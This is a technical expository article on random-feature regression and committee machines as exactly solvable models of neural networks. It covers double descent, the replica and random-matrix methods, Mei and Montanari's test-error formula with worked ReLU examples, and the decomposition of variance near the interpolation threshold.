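# Random features and committee machines as solvable models of neural networks

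## What it means to solve a model of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. The networks used in present-day image and language software have so many weights, in so many layers, that nobody can calculate their error on new examples before training them. Theorists can do this for some much simpler networks. They call a model solved when they have an equation, or a short list of equations, that gives this error without training the model. Random-feature regression and the committee machine are two such models, both based on a network with a single hidden layer.

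### One network, two ways to freeze it

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x/√d) + a₂σ(w₂·x/√d) + … + a_K σ(w_K·x/√d).

Each of the K terms is a hidden unit, and unit k has its own d incoming weights, wₖ. It computes the weighted sum wₖ·x, divides by √d to keep the result at an ordinary size, and applies the activation function σ, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network then combines the units' outputs using the output weights aₖ. Such a small network is worth studying because, with enough hidden units, it can approximate any smooth function as closely as one likes, according to *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), a review of statistical physics' contributions to the field.

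Training both layers at once is hard to analyse because the learned parameters multiply one another and nearly all of them appear inside σ. Freezing either layer makes the analysis easier.

Suppose first that the incoming weights are random and fixed. The hidden units then compute N new measurements of the input, called random features, and learning reduces to linear regression on them, which has a single best answer and a formula for it. Loureiro (2024), in *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, traces the idea to papers from 2006 to 2008, including two by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who wanted to approximate kernel methods with less computation. A kernel method predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each stored example, which is slow when there are many.

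A committee machine instead fixes every output weight at 1 and trains only the incoming weights, so each unit has an equal vote in the output. In the first version that physicists analysed, in 1992, each unit received a separate part of the input. A year later, Holm Schwarze and John Hertz analysed a version in which every unit receives the whole input. The committee machine keeps more of what makes neural networks difficult, because the learned weights are still inside σ. There is therefore no formula for the best weights, and the search for them can get stuck.

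The two models also differ in a way that is central to the theory: one is an extreme case of lazy training, and the other requires feature learning. In lazy training, the hidden units barely change, and many tiny adjustments add up to the right output. In feature learning, the hidden units adapt to the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a 2019 demonstration that trains a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate one with three, varying only a constant that multiplies the output. When the constant is 0.1, the incoming weights grow and line up with the three directions that matter. When it is 30, they hardly move, although the training error still drops. In a random features model the incoming weights do not move at all, whereas a committee machine can learn only by changing its features.

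### Two errors and a curve with two descents

The training error is the average error on the n examples used for fitting, and the test error is the average error on new examples from the same source. Random-feature regression chooses the output weights that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (λ/2) Σₖ aₖ²,

where yᵢ is the correct answer, or label, for example i. The second term is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. In the ridgeless limit, λ → 0, it matters only as a tie-breaker: if many settings fit the examples exactly, the method picks the one with the smallest weights.

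With a fixed set of n examples and few features, the model is too crude, and adding features lowers the test error. With more features, the model starts to fit the noise in the labels and the error climbs. When the number of features N reaches n, the model has as many adjustable weights as examples and can fit all of them exactly for the first time. The error spikes at this point, called the interpolation threshold, then keeps falling as more features are added. Loureiro plots the test error against the number of features for ridgeless random features with n = 1.5d, and simulations with only d = 500 inputs match the theoretical curve. The shape has been known as double descent since 2019, when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described it in trained networks as well as in simple models.

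A statistics textbook would have led one to expect the first half of the curve and a warning against the second.

### What worst-case bounds could not explain

Classical learning theory limits the gap between test and training error with a worst-case bound that holds for every function the model could represent. The bound weakens as that collection of functions grows richer. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed how little such bounds explain about the networks people were using. The experimenters took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained the usual networks with the usual settings. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels, but its test accuracy was 9.78%,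 no better than guessing. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same network also reached 100% in training but classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. Cropping the images at random and penalising large weights raised that only to 89.05%.

Even a two-layer network with 512 hidden units fitted 99.34% of the random labels. When trained on the true labels, it reached 50.51% test accuracy, about five times chance.

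Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of richness, is defined as the ability of a model's functions to match random labels. If a network matches them perfectly, the measure takes its largest possible value and the bound guarantees nothing. Bounds based on the VC dimension, a related count of how many points a model can label in every possible way, have the same problem. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model changes when one example is replaced, but it takes no account of the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network that scores 86% from the one that scores 10%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the argument: if the networks had in effect a simple class of functions, random labels would have produced a high training error, and they did not. This does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the size of the weights, though Zhang and colleagues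 considered some bounds based on weight size and judged that they did not seem to explain the results either.

They also reported that, on small data sets, kernel methods predicted well without regularisation. So a model does not need depth to fit all its training data and still predict well, and a random-feature model, which approximates a kernel method, is a reasonable place to look for an explanation.

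Physicists, meanwhile, were calculating the typical case rather than the worst case, for a specified source of data. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) recounts that early calculations of this kind found some models jumping abruptly to perfect prediction as the number of examples grew, where worst-case bounds had described a smooth improvement. Those bounds could not show the jump because they had to hold for every data source.

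### Teacher, student and very many dimensions

In Cui's account, a typical-case calculation has to specify the distribution of the inputs, the function that produces the labels, and the learner with its training procedure. The inputs are usually Gaussian, meaning that each input x consists of d independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. To produce the labels, theorists use a teacher, which is a fixed network, often with some added noise. The network that learns from these labels is called the student. A teacher whose output depends on x only through one weighted sum, w*·x, is a single-index target, and one whose output depends on a few such sums, such as a committee machine with a few units, is a multi-index target.

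The last ingredient is the proportional limit, in which d and n grow to infinity while their ratio n/d stays fixed. For random features, N also grows, with N/d fixed, while for the usual committee machine K stays small and fixed.

The limit is useful because of what happens to the test error. Take the plainest case, a teacher w*·x/√d and a student w·x/√d. For a new Gaussian input, these two outputs are themselves a pair of Gaussian variables, so three numbers describe them completely: the variances w*·w*/d and w·w/d, and the covariance w·w*/d. Physicists call such scaled products overlaps. Write them as ρ, Q and R. The average squared difference between teacher and student is then

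ρ − 2R + Q.

The student may have a million weights, but its error depends on them only through R and Q. A committee machine's error likewise depends on its weights only through a small table of overlaps, one for each pair of units.

Each overlap is also an average over d coordinates, and such an average typically fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√d. When d is large, different training sets drawn from the same source therefore give nearly the same test error. The contributions to each average are not independent, because the student's weights depend on the data, so a large part of any proof is showing that the overlaps still fluctuate little. Simon and colleagues compare such limits with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles and apply to a real container of gas.

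What remains is to find where the overlaps settle. For ridgeless linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance τ², Loureiro's answer for n > d is an excess test error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

τ² / (n/d − 1).

The excess is τ² with twice as many examples as dimensions, and τ²/10 with eleven times as many. It is infinite at n = d, and the contribution of the noise also diverges as n approaches d from below. The formula for this model, about the simplest solved one there is, depends on n and d only through their ratio, and not on which examples were drawn.

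It is unclear whether a real data set is in the proportional regime. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 70,000 images of d = 784 pixels each. The number of images can be read as about 89d, 3d^1.5 or d²/9. Loureiro thinks the choice often matters little, because the limiting formulas stay close to the behavior at finite size.

### Splitting an activation function into parts

For networks with hidden units, the calculation also depends on the activation function σ, again only through a few numbers. Any reasonable activation function can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, each multiplied by a number called its Hermite coefficient. These polynomials are uncorrelated with one another when the input z is a standard Gaussian.

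In *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019), Song Mei and Andrea Montanari need only three quantities, where G is a standard Gaussian variable and E means the average:

- the constant part, μ₀ = E[σ(G)]
- the linear part, μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)]
- everything else lumped together, μ*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²

For the ReLU, the constant part is the integral of z times the bell curve over positive z, which equals 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The linear part is the integral of z² times the bell curve over positive z, which is 1/2 because the integral over all z is 1. The average of σ(G)² is the same integral, so it is also 1/2. Subtracting the squares of the constant and linear parts leaves a remainder of 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 = 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. The linear part accounts for 73% of the ReLU's total variance of 0.341.

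A single number, μ*, can summarize the higher coefficients because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two random weight vectors have a cosine of order 1/√d, about 0.01 when d is 10,000. The linear parts of two units are correlated in proportion to that cosine, the quadratic parts in proportion to its square, and the cubic parts in proportion to its cube. Across many units, the linear parts still carry a shared signal about x, while the rest behaves almost like independent noise of variance μ*². This observation is the basis for Gaussian equivalence, the claim that random features can be replaced by Gaussian variables with the same means and covariances without changing the errors.

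### Two ways of doing the calculation

The replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, gives every setting of the weights a score, e raised to minus β times its training loss, and adds the scores into a total, Z. As β grows, the settings that fit best dominate the total. The average of log Z over all training sets contains the information about the overlaps, but it is hard to compute directly, so the method uses the identity log Z = lim (Zˢ − 1)/s as s → 0. For a whole number s, Zˢ describes s copies of the student, called replicas, trained on the same data. Averaging over the data leaves an expression that involves only the overlaps of the copies with one another and with the teacher, and for large d one set of overlap values dominates it. The usual next step is to assume replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies has the same overlap, and then let s shrink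 to zero. Loureiro identifies two steps that nobody has justified in general: using a result derived for whole numbers when s is near zero, and swapping the order of two limits. Replica symmetry has been proved in some settings, including problems with a single valley and the Bayes-optimal learner, which is given everything about how the data were generated except the teacher's weights.

Random matrix theory starts from the formula for ridge regression. If Φ is the n × N matrix of features for n examples, the fitted weights are (ΦᵀΦ/n + λI)⁻¹Φᵀy/n, and the test error combines terms that contain the inverse. In large dimensions, one can replace this random inverse with a fixed matrix without changing those terms. For plain linear regression on d-dimensional Gaussian inputs, the fixed matrix has a larger ridge penalty κ in place of λ, where κ solves 1 − λ/κ = (d/n)/(1 + κ). A shortage of data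 therefore acts like a ridge penalty even when λ = 0. With half as many examples as dimensions, for instance, κ = 1.

Random matrix theory gives proofs, including Mei and Montanari's proof of the random-feature result. It works best when the fitted weights have an explicit formula, which in practice means squared error. The replica method covers many more losses and learners, including committee machines, but its results are conjectures. Mathematicians have since confirmed several of them by other methods. For example, Gabrié and colleagues cite a 2018 proof of a prediction from the early 1990s that a committee machine's units start to match individual teacher units only beyond a critical number of examples.

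### The case for stand-ins, and the case against

Simon and colleagues defend solvable models by analogy with physics. Few systems of interest are exactly a harmonic oscillator (an idealised weight on a spring) or a hydrogen atom, but physicists learned from solving these two which effects to look for elsewhere. Simon and colleagues want the same for deep learning, for scientific, practical and safety reasons. On safety, they argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly, and that a theory with the right variables and mechanisms would help with reliability, oversight and control. They also hope it would give a firmer basis to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. These are hopes for a mature theory, and solving the committee machine is not enough to achieve them.

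The analogy with the harmonic oscillator is stronger for random features than for the committee machine. The oscillator is useful because almost any system behaves like one when it moves only slightly from equilibrium. Lazy training gives a similar justification for models with fixed features, because very wide networks become linear in their weights when those weights are scaled in a certain way. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that these linear models miss feature learning and often overestimate how many examples a network needs. The committee machine does learn features, but no standard network approaches its limit of infinitely many inputs and only a few hidden units, a regime that Gabrié and colleagues call atypical.

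Solvable models also simplify the data. Gaussian inputs have no structure of their own, so everything there is to learn lies in the teacher, whereas photographs and sentences are highly structured. Loureiro points out that even finding the directions of greatest variation in MNIST, without using the labels, reveals something of how the digits cluster. Simon and colleagues accept that a theory of learning will also need a theory of data, and that the systems theorists understand today are primitive compared with a large language model.

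An exact formula establishes what happens in the model, but it leaves open the more important question of whether the same effect occurs, and for the same reason, when the inputs are photographs or text and every layer is trained.

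## The exact test error of random-feature regression

Random features began as a shortcut for kernel methods. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of their transformed versions, φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ may have infinitely many coordinates. Kernel ridge regression learns one coefficient for each of the n training inputs, which requires an n × n table of similarities.

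By 2007 that table had become a problem. Rahimi and Recht estimated in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* that a kernel classifier might take days to train on half a million examples, even on the most powerful workstation. Their remedy works for kernels that depend only on x − x′. By Bochner's theorem, such a kernel, suitably scaled, is the Fourier transform of a probability distribution over frequencies. They draw a frequency vector ω from that distribution and a phase b uniformly between 0 and 2π, then compute the feature √2 cos(ω·x + b). Averaged over b, the product of this feature at x and at x′ is cos(ω·(x − x′)), and averaging over ω as well gives exactly k(x, x′). With N independent draws, the mean product differs from the kernel by roughly 1/√N. Linear ridge regression on the N features therefore approximates kernel ridge regression, and it amounts to training the second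 layer of a two-layer network with cosine units while the first layer stays fixed.

*On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (Wang, 2026) states that training takes on the order of nN² operations, compared with n³ for the exact method. On a census data set with 18,000 examples, Rahimi and Recht's method with 500 cosine features took 36 seconds and gave an error of 5%, while an exact kernel machine took 13 minutes and gave 9%. On a forest-cover data set with 522,000 examples, 5,000 cosine features gave an error of 11.6%, while an exact machine took 44 hours and gave 2.2%. Their explanation was that cosine features suit smooth interpolation, whereas the forest-cover task benefits from memorising nearby examples.

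These experiments used N far smaller than n because random features save computation only when N is below n. Much of the later theory cannot determine whether extra features would still improve the predictions. Wang, for instance, proves how fast the error shrinks as n grows, even for targets outside the kernel's own class of functions and for noise with occasional extreme values. Such rates hold only up to constant factors, so they cannot reveal a spike in the error at a particular N.

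### The model

Mei and Montanari calculate the exact test error for any ratio of N to n in *The generalization error of random features regression*.

- **Inputs.** Each x is uniform on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. For large d this is almost the same as d independent Gaussian coordinates.
- **Features.** There are N of them, σ(wₖ·x/√d), with each wₖ drawn uniformly from the same sphere. Any common activation function will do.
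- **Labels.** y = β₀ + β·x + g(x) + noise. The linear part β·x has variance F₁² and the noise has variance τ². The optional nonlinear part g has variance F∗². It is a random function, but the same one for every example.
- **Fitting.** The output weights minimise the mean squared training error plus (N/d)λ Σₖ aₖ². The factor N/d, absent from the simpler ridge formula given earlier, keeps penalties comparable as N changes.

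Test error here means the mean squared distance from the noise-free target at a new input. The result holds in the proportional limit.

Apart from a rescaling of λ, the activation function affects the answer only through ζ = μ₁/μ∗, the size of its linear part relative to everything above it. For the ReLU, ζ = 0.5/0.301 = 1.66 and ζ² = 2.75. (The paper's introduction defines ζ as the square of this ratio, which does not fit its later formulas.)

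### From a random matrix to two equations

Write Z for the n × N matrix of features, with entries σ(wₖ·xᵢ/√d)/√d. Ridge regression has the explicit solution

a = R Zᵀy/√d, where R = (ZᵀZ + λ(N/d)(n/d) I)⁻¹.

Putting this into the test error produces one term that contains R once and another that contains it twice. They also involve the correlation of each feature with the target, and an N × N matrix of average products between features. The Hermite coefficients simplify that matrix. Up to a negligible error, it has μ₀² in every entry, plus μ₁² times the scaled inner products wⱼ·wₖ/d, plus μ∗² on the diagonal. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so one can also average over the direction of β. The test error becomes

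F₁²(1 − 2Ψ₁ + Ψ₂) + (τ² + F∗²)Ψ₃ + F∗².

Each Ψ is 1/d times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a matrix. These matrices are products of R with Z and with the matrices of inner products of the weights and of the inputs.

These traces depend not only on the singular values of Z but also on how its singular vectors line up with the inputs and the weights. Mei and Montanari therefore work with a larger square matrix A, which has N + n rows and contains Z and its transpose in its off-diagonal blocks. They add five matrices to the blocks, each multiplied by a dummy variable that they later set to zero. The derivative of log det A with respect to a dummy variable is the trace of A⁻¹ times the matrix that variable multiplies. They choose the five matrices so that the first and second derivatives of log det A give Ψ₁, Ψ₂ and Ψ₃.

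The remaining step is to compute the log-determinant. If we subtract a complex number ξ from every diagonal entry of A, the derivative of the log-determinant with respect to ξ is minus the trace of (A − ξI)⁻¹. We can find this trace with a leave-one-out argument. If we delete the row and column for a single feature, the Schur complement formula expresses that feature's diagonal entry in the inverse through the matrix that remains. Removing one feature among thousands barely changes the trace of the inverse, so this trace must satisfy an equation in terms of itself. Deleting an example instead of a feature gives another such equation.

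Most of the work in the proof is handling the dependence between the deleted column and the remaining matrix, which both involve the same inputs. We split every vector into a component along the deleted feature's weight vector and a component perpendicular to it. The first component carries most of the dependence.

With the dummy variables at zero, and after rescaling by μ∗, the two coupled equations are

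ν₁ = (N/d) / [−ξ − ν₂ − ζ²ν₂/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)]

ν₂ = (n/d) / [−ξ − ν₁ − ζ²ν₁/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)].

Here ν₁ is the features' share of the trace and ν₂ is the examples' share. Exchanging N and n exchanges the two. The ridge penalty enters through ξ = i√(λNn)/(μ∗d). Integrating over ξ recovers the log-determinant in closed form, and differentiating that gives the theorem:

test error → F₁²·B + (τ² + F∗²)·V + F∗².

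B is the error from reproducing the linear target imperfectly, and V is the error that one unit of noise variance causes. Both are ratios of polynomials in the product ν₁ν₂, with coefficients that depend on ζ, N/d and n/d.

### Working the formula for ReLU features

In print the polynomials run to several lines, but in the ridgeless limit they collapse. Let m be the smaller of N/d and n/d, and let s (which is −ζ²ν₁ν₂) be the positive solution of

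s/ζ² + s/(1 + s) = m.

For a linear target without noise, some algebra turns the paper's ridgeless theorem into

B = (n/d)(N/d + s²/ζ²) / ( |N/d − n/d| · [m(1 + s)² − s²] ),

which is the test error as a fraction of F₁². A model that answered zero every time would score 1.

With three examples per dimension (n/d = 3) and half as many features as examples (N/d = 1.5), m = 1.5 and s = 2.23, because 2.23/2.75 + 2.23/3.23 = 0.81 + 0.69 = 1.5. The numerator is 3 × (1.5 + 1.80) = 9.91, the denominator is 1.5 × (15.63 − 4.97) = 16.0, and the error is 0.62. With twice as many features as examples, N/d = 6, so m = 3 and s = 5.90. The numerator is 3 × (6 + 12.66) = 56.0, the denominator is 3 × 108.1 = 324, and the error is 0.17. When N is very large, the two factors that contain N/d cancel, and the error approaches 3/108.1 = 0.028.

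| N/d | Features per example, N/n | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | infinite |
| 6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.044 |
| very large | very large | 0.028 |

The test error at N/d = 1.5 is about the lowest before the peak. At N/d = 2.7, the fitted model is already worse than one that always predicts zero.

Mei and Montanari simulated this case, with ReLU features, n/d = 3 and no noise, at several values of d, with 20 runs for each point. They used λ = 10⁻⁸ because the computation was unstable at λ = 0, and then repeated the simulations with λ = 10⁻³. The simulated errors followed the theoretical curves closely for both values of λ.

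Plain linear regression on the raw inputs would recover this target exactly, because n exceeds d and the labels have no noise, so the example gives no reason to use random features. The error of 0.028 that remains with unlimited features comes from the ReLU's nonlinear part.

### The peak, the second descent and the ridge penalty

The test error peaks at N = n even when the labels have no noise. In plain linear regression with a correctly specified model, only label noise makes the error infinite at the threshold. In random-feature regression, B has the factor |N/d − n/d| in its denominator, so the error diverges there even for a noiseless linear target. V diverges there too. This matters in applications because many machine-learning tasks have nearly noiseless labels.

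Mei and Montanari prove that ridgeless B and V both keep falling as N grows beyond the threshold. The lowest error is at very large N. In earlier solvable models, based on linear regression with random inputs, the error was lowest with fewer parameters than examples unless the model included a special mismatch with the target. For a fixed positive λ, Mei and Montanari give no proof, but the minimum was at very large N in every case they plotted.

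Their plots also show the peak shrinking as the penalty grows. When n/d = 10 and the linear signal is either five times or one-fifth as strong as the noise, choosing the best λ for each N removes the peak. The error then falls steadily as features are added, with no double descent.

When N is very large, the best penalty λ depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, F₁²/(τ² + F∗²). Below a critical value of this ratio, some positive λ gives the lowest test error. More surprisingly, the best λ above that value is zero, so the best learner of this type fits its noisy training labels almost perfectly. The paper proves this result, but the inequality signs in its formal statement are reversed.

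### Self-induced regularisation

The explanation lies in the table of similarities that random features were meant to avoid. When N is very large, the learner uses the training inputs only through the kernel values

(1/N) Σₖ σ(wₖ·xᵢ/√d) σ(wₖ·xⱼ/√d).

For the ReLU, the nonlinear remainder adds about 0.091 to every diagonal entry. It adds almost nothing to the other entries, because two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so an off-diagonal entry is just a constant plus 0.25 times xᵢ·xⱼ/d. The table is therefore the one linear regression would use, with a constant added to every entry and an extra 0.091 on the diagonal.

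Adding a number to the diagonal has the same effect as a ridge penalty, so Mei and Montanari call it self-induced regularisation. They say this intuition is essentially right for very wide networks, but warn that the off-diagonal entries are random and too large to ignore.

One can make the intuition precise by rearranging their formula for very large N. For a linear target, random-feature regression with penalty λ then has the same test error as ordinary linear regression on the raw inputs with penalty

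(λ + μ∗²d/n) / μ₁².

Setting λ to zero still leaves a penalty of d/(nζ²), which is 0.12 for the ReLU at n/d = 3. For linear regression on such inputs, the best penalty is d/n divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. If the ratio is 2, the best penalty is 0.17, so a positive λ has to make up the difference. If the ratio is 5, the best penalty is 0.07. The ReLU's built-in penalty is already nearly twice that, so any positive λ increases the test error. The critical ratio, at which the built-in penalty equals the best one, is therefore ζ², or 2.75 for the ReLU. The paper gives a longer expression for it that contains n/d, but n/d cancels out.

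The finding is less paradoxical than it seems, because although the model fits noisy labels without an explicit penalty, the linear part of what it learns, the only part that helps on new inputs, is the same as a regularised regression would give. The finding is also narrower than it seems, because zero penalty is not optimal when the activation function can be chosen freely. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 and n/d = 3, very many ReLU features with λ = 0 give an error of 0.092 F₁². An activation with a smaller nonlinear remainder and a tuned positive λ would give a slightly lower error of 0.087 F₁².

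### Where the theorem stops

The theorem requires λ to stay positive and fixed while d grows, and λ can shrink to zero only afterwards. The results therefore cover near-interpolators, but not networks that interpolate their data exactly, which have λ = 0 from the start. Mei and Montanari could only conjecture that the same formula holds for those networks. Similarly, "very large N" means N larger than any fixed multiple of d.

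The restriction to n proportional to d has more serious consequences. In the formula for the test error, the nonlinear variance F∗² appears twice: once beside the noise variance τ², and once on its own as a floor that no number of features can lower. The learner cannot estimate the nonlinear part of the target at all, and that part disturbs the estimate of the linear part just as label noise would. A simulation with d = 100 and n = 300 makes the point with three targets:

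- x₁, with noise of variance 0.5 in the labels
- x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2, without noise
- x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, without noise

The linear part has variance 1 in all three cases, and the nonlinear part or the noise has variance 0.5. The theory predicts the same error in guessing a new label for all of them, and the simulated errors were very close. (These nonlinear parts are fixed functions, whereas the theorem assumes a random one, so the experiment also suggests that the formula holds more widely than the proof.)

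The failure occurs because 300 examples cannot determine the roughly 5,000 coefficients of a quadratic function of 100 inputs. The second target depends only on x₁, but frozen random features cannot adapt to that. Learning a polynomial of degree k with them takes on the order of dᵏ examples and features. When n is proportional to d, even very wide random features fit curved functions no better than a linear function does, though one might expect them to behave like a kernel method that can fit such functions.

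The model is also restrictive about the data. The inputs have no preferred directions, the examples are independent, and the loss is squared error.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Theorists have since removed several of these restrictions, though the resulting formulas are usually less explicit. For example, training examples are no longer independent under data augmentation, the routine practice of adding altered copies of existing examples, such as rotated or noisy versions of a photograph. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) derives the test error for this case. The features can come from a frozen network of any depth, provided that its outputs do not change too abruptly with the input. The labels may depend on quite different features from the learner's.

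The learner minimises 1 − α times the error on the original examples, plus α times the average error over all possible altered copies, plus a ridge penalty. The calculation again uses a leave-one-out argument, but it removes an original example together with the average of its copies, so quantities that were single numbers in the independent case become 2 × 2 matrices. The resulting formula depends only on the means and covariances of the features, the labels, and the changes that augmentation makes to them.

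When the learner has the right features and the alterations leave both the labels and the average features unchanged, augmentation acts like a ridge penalty that is stronger in some directions than in others. While λ adds the same amount in every direction, augmentation adds α times the covariance of the altered features. Augmentation helps if the alterations vary aspects of the input that carry no information about the label, and does harm if they blur aspects that do.

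Morisset and colleagues first checked the formula on synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions. One random network produced the labels and a different random network supplied the learner's 700 features. The formula matched the simulations well for λ of 0.01 and above, and less well as λ approached zero. Augmenting the data by replacing random input coordinates with noise lowered the test error across that range. It mainly reduced the variance, which is the part of the error due to chance differences between training sets. The bias barely rose until the augmentation was unrealistically strong, whereas in the correctly specified case more regularisation normally increases bias. They explain that a learner with the wrong features already has so much bias that augmentation adds little to it.

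The second test used the MNIST handwritten digits. The task was to predict the 25 pixels of a 5 × 5 patch at the centre of each image from the other 759. With raw pixels as features, the predicted and measured errors were almost indistinguishable for three kinds of augmentation. With a nonlinear feature map, the agreement was still good but visibly worse around the peak.

This match is better evidence than a simulation with spherical inputs, because the digits were not designed to suit the theory. However, the formula used covariances taken from the full MNIST training set, so the result checks the formula but is not a prediction from first principles. The proof does not fully explain the match either. Unlike Mei and Montanari's theorem, it lets λ shrink as n grows, but it guarantees accuracy only to order 1/(λ^4.5 √n), so λ must fall more slowly than n^(−1/9) for this bound to shrink. For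 60,000 images, n^(−1/9) is about 0.3, and the MNIST experiments used λ = 0.001, so the formula works far outside the range in which the bound is informative.

Other recent calculations change what the model is trained to fit. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) uses the replica method to find the training and test errors when the model is trained to match both the target's values and its slopes in a few directions. In the proportional limit, the network and those slopes again behave like noisy linear functions of the input. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) gives a formula for the test error when the labels come from another random-feature model. *The φ Curve* (2025) builds on formulas for the bias and variance of random-feature ridge regression that Defilippis and colleagues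 derived in 2024, which have a version for finite n and N as well as for the infinite limit.

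## Why the test error peaks and what spare capacity buys

The peak at the interpolation threshold is easiest to explain in ordinary least squares, where the derivation takes only a few lines.

### Dividing the noise by small numbers

Suppose that n examples each have p features, all independent standard Gaussian numbers, and that the labels are a linear function of the features plus noise of variance τ². Write X for the n × p matrix of features. When p is smaller than n, least squares has a single best set of weights, and the noise shifts each weight by a random amount. The variance of that shift is τ² divided by a squared length, namely that of the part of the weight's column in X that lies outside the span of the other p − 1 columns. This squared length is a sum of n − p + 1 squared Gaussians, and its reciprocal averages 1/(n − p − 1). The p weights together therefore add

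τ²p/(n − p − 1)

to the test error, the expression that Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, also gives for Gaussian data. Above the threshold, ridgeless regression fits every label exactly, and the same argument applied to the rows of X gives

τ²n/(p − n − 1).

For n = 100, the two formulas give:

| Features p | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX (approximate) | Error added by the noise |
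| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 8.6 | 1.0τ² |
| 90 | 0.26 | 10τ² |
| 110 | 0.24 | 11τ² |
| 200 | 17 | 1.0τ² |
| 1,000 | 470 | 0.11τ² |

The middle column explains the last one. With 90 features and 100 examples, each feature column has only 11 dimensions in which to differ from the other 89, so some combination of features hardly varies across the examples and has an eigenvalue near zero. Least squares estimates the weight of that combination from almost no signal, dividing the noise by a tiny number. The total error from noise is τ² times the sum of 1/s over the non-zero eigenvalues s. With 200 features, the 100 rows have many dimensions in which to differ, and no non-zero eigenvalue is small. A ridge penalty replaces each 1/s with s/(s + nλ)², which never exceeds 1/(4nλ), so the peak shrinks as λ grows.

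The test error of random-feature regression peaks even without label noise. Bach analyses a simpler problem that shows why, in which the learner sees only N random projections of each d-dimensional input. This is equivalent to using random features with a linear activation function. Below the threshold, the part of the target that the projections miss acts as extra noise. If this part has variance L, it adds L to the test error directly and a further L·N/(n − N) as noise, for a total of L/(1 − N/n). With d = 400 input coordinates of equal variance, n = 200 and N = 100, the projections miss three quarters of the target's variance, the factor 1/(1 − N/n) doubles this, and the test error is 1.5 times that of a model that always predicts zero.

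### Which randomness causes the peak

The predictions of a random-feature model depend on the random draws of the label noise, the training inputs and the features. To measure their effects separately, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, applied the replica method to ReLU features and a noisy linear target. The noise variance is how much redrawing only the label noise changes a prediction. The feature variance is how much redrawing the features, with the inputs fixed, changes the prediction averaged over the noise. The sampling variance is how much redrawing the inputs changes the prediction averaged over both the noise and the features. The bias is the error of the prediction averaged over all three.

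As λ approaches zero, the noise variance and the feature variance become infinite at the threshold N = n. The sampling variance and the bias stay finite and are constant beyond the threshold, so the second descent comes entirely from the noise and feature variances. With unlimited features, the feature variance vanishes but some noise variance remains. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute the feature variance to the nonlinear part of the ReLU, which doesn't help fit a linear target and which the model overfits as if it were noise. Simulations with d = 200 closely matched the predicted curves.

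A weakness of this split, as Adlam and Pennington pointed out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2020), is that the variance it attributes to each source depends on the order of averaging. Suppose a prediction is the product of two random signs, one set by the features and the other by the training inputs. With the inputs fixed, redrawing the features can flip the prediction, so the features seem to cause all the variance, but the inputs seem to cause all of it if the features are fixed instead. After averaging over either sign, the other explains none of the variance.

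Adlam and Pennington therefore credit each source only with the variance it explains by itself, and give every combination of sources its own term. In random-feature regression, five of these terms are nonzero. The table also shows how each term changes when one averages the predictions of M networks with independent features but the same training data.

| Source of variance | At N = n, λ → 0 | Where d'Ascoli and colleagues count it | Average of M networks |
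| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features alone | finite | feature variance | divided by M |
| Inputs alone | finite | sampling variance | unchanged |
| Features with inputs | infinite | feature variance | divided by M |
| Inputs with label noise | finite | noise variance | unchanged |
| Features, inputs and label noise | infinite | noise variance | divided by M |

The two papers agree on the mathematics and differ only in how they divide the error into terms. Both infinite terms require an unlucky match between a particular draw of features and a particular set of inputs, which produces eigenvalues near zero. One of them remains when the labels have no noise. Mei and Montanari's term B includes it, because B combines the bias with the first three rows of the table, so B is infinite at the threshold. The bias itself stays finite there, and Adlam and Pennington prove that it never rises with width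 in the ridgeless case.

### What averaging several networks removes

Averaging M networks shrinks the peak in proportion to 1/M. With infinitely many networks, the test error beyond the threshold is flat and equals that of a single network with infinitely many features. Below the threshold, averaging many small networks acts like a kernel method with a larger ridge penalty, which can be too large.

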